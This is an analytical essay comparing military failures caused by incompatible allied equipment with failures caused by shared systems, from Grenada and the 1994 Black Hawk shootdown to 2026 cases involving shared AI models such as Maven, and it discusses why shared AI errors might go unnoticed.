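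On 27 October, Navy aircraft in Grenada mistakenly attacked an American brigade's command post, causing 17 casualties. The team directing the aircraft had not coordinated properly with the brigade's staff. Incompatible radios probably made coordination harder, but poor planning also contributed, and common equipment alone might not have prevented the attack. Grenada is also not strictly an alliance case, because most of the trouble arose between services of one country.

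During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO members bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. Many European aircraft lacked radios that could exchange secure messages with American aircraft, so aircrews and controllers sometimes had to speak on open channels, where the enemy could listen. The Pentagon's report to Congress after the campaign concluded that this had compromised operational security.

NATO lost no aircrew to enemy fire during the campaign, and no one can say how many targets escaped because someone overheard a warning. The problem did show that forces with incompatible secure systems use whatever method they all have, even if it is the least safe. If allies' AI platforms cannot exchange target reports, staffs may send the reports by ordinary email or read them out over the radio. Information could then leak between the platforms even if each one were secure and accurate.

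### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

The deadliest case in either group happened on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. All 26 people aboard died, including British, French and Turkish officers and five Kurds.

Aircraft were supposed to change their identification code when they entered the zone. The Black Hawks still had the code for flights outside it, so the F-15s got no answer when they sent an electronic challenge with the code for flights inside. A second, encrypted check also failed to identify the helicopters reliably, and investigators could not establish why.

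The radios did not match either. The F-15s had frequency-hopping radios, which switch frequencies to resist jamming, and the Black Hawks did not. The helicopters were also still on the channel for flights outside the zone. The fighter pilots therefore never spoke to the helicopter crews before attacking them.

Incompatibility was only one of the causes. The crew of an American radar aircraft, who were supposed to control traffic in the zone, had been in contact with the helicopters but did not warn the fighters. The F-15 pilots then flew past the Black Hawks, which carried external fuel tanks, and mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. Either better radios or an accurate warning from the radar aircraft would have given the pilots another chance to discover the error.

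The operation had run for more than 1,000 days without a major accident. The Army and Air Force had followed different procedures for much of that time, so the accident-free record did not show that the arrangements were safe.

AI could create a new version of this problem. Suppose Poland trains a recognition model on pictures of Polish and Russian vehicles, and its ally Spain sends vehicles of types that are not in those pictures. The model may label a Spanish vehicle as Russian because that is the closest match in its training data. The allies could reduce this risk by exchanging labelled pictures of their equipment, without adopting the same model.

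### Comparing the two groups

The cases differ in how much harm they caused and how quickly the forces recovered.

| Case | What was shared or missing | Known harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starshield, 2026 | Shared satellite service | Failed missions and some drone hits, with no public total | About ten days in October; incomplete by 27 November |
| Claude in Maven, 2026 | Model shared across Pentagon systems | No reported losses | Removal took about seven months |
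| F-35, 2018 | Shared engine part | One aircraft lost, no deaths | Most aircraft cleared within four days |
| Patriot, 2003 | Shared software, but missing links and codes | Two aircraft and three lives lost | Second shootdown ten days after the first |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Mismatched codes and radios | Two aircraft and 26 lives lost | New procedures soon afterwards; radios took longer |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Too few compatible secure radios | Compromised security, extent unknown | Open channels at once; new radios took years |
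| Grenada, 1983 | Incompatible radios and poor coordination | 17 casualties in one mistaken attack | Improvised at the time; reforms took years |

In these cases, more people died because of incompatibility than because of shared faults. Almost all of the difference comes from the Black Hawks, and one more accident could reverse it. If the F-35's fuel tube had failed in several aircraft during a battle, the losses could have been far greater than the one aircraft lost in peacetime. Shared systems seem to have more potential for sudden, widespread losses, while poor compatibility creates some risk whenever allied units meet.

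How hard it is to recover depends on what has to change. Allies can often work around incompatible radios within hours, for example by using an open channel or sending a liaison officer. But these workarounds are slow or unsafe, and new equipment takes years. A shared physical part can be easier to repair because the same fix works everywhere. Claude's removal suggests that shared models would be harder to replace than fuel tubes. In Ukraine's case, only the supplier or the US government could lift the limit.

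The table cannot show which kind of failure is more common. These are well-known cases chosen to illustrate particular problems, and nobody counted all the operations in which shared or incompatible systems worked well enough. Fatal accidents are also more likely to lead to public inquiries, while a garbled message that delayed an attack by an hour may leave no public record.

A count of publicly known failures could be misleading. Suppose that, in every 1,000 operations, a shared fault causes serious harm once and incompatibility causes it ten times. If the public learns of every shared fault but only one in ten cases of incompatibility, the two will look equally common.

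Even a known total may not give a useful rate. Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000, but this rate understates the risk to aircraft that passed near a battery, because many sorties never did. To estimate that risk, analysts would need to know how many friendly aircraft each battery tracked and how often the software misclassified them.

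### Why a shared AI error could go unnoticed

Militaries are even further from having such figures for AI. Kane and Chaudhry report tests from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. They add that nobody can say how many of its identifications were correct during the campaign against Iran. Those tests predate the campaign and the models may have improved since, but outsiders cannot tell without newer results.

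People may also blame AI for an error it didn't cause. During the campaign, an American strike hit an Iranian school and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a distinct AI error. If so, connecting existing records better might have done more to prevent the strike than using a different model.

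The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that shared AI errors are rare, because allies have only recently begun using the newest models in combat and keep most results secret. If three countries misidentified the same decoy on different days, each might record the error as a mistake by its own analysts and never learn that the same model caused all three errors.
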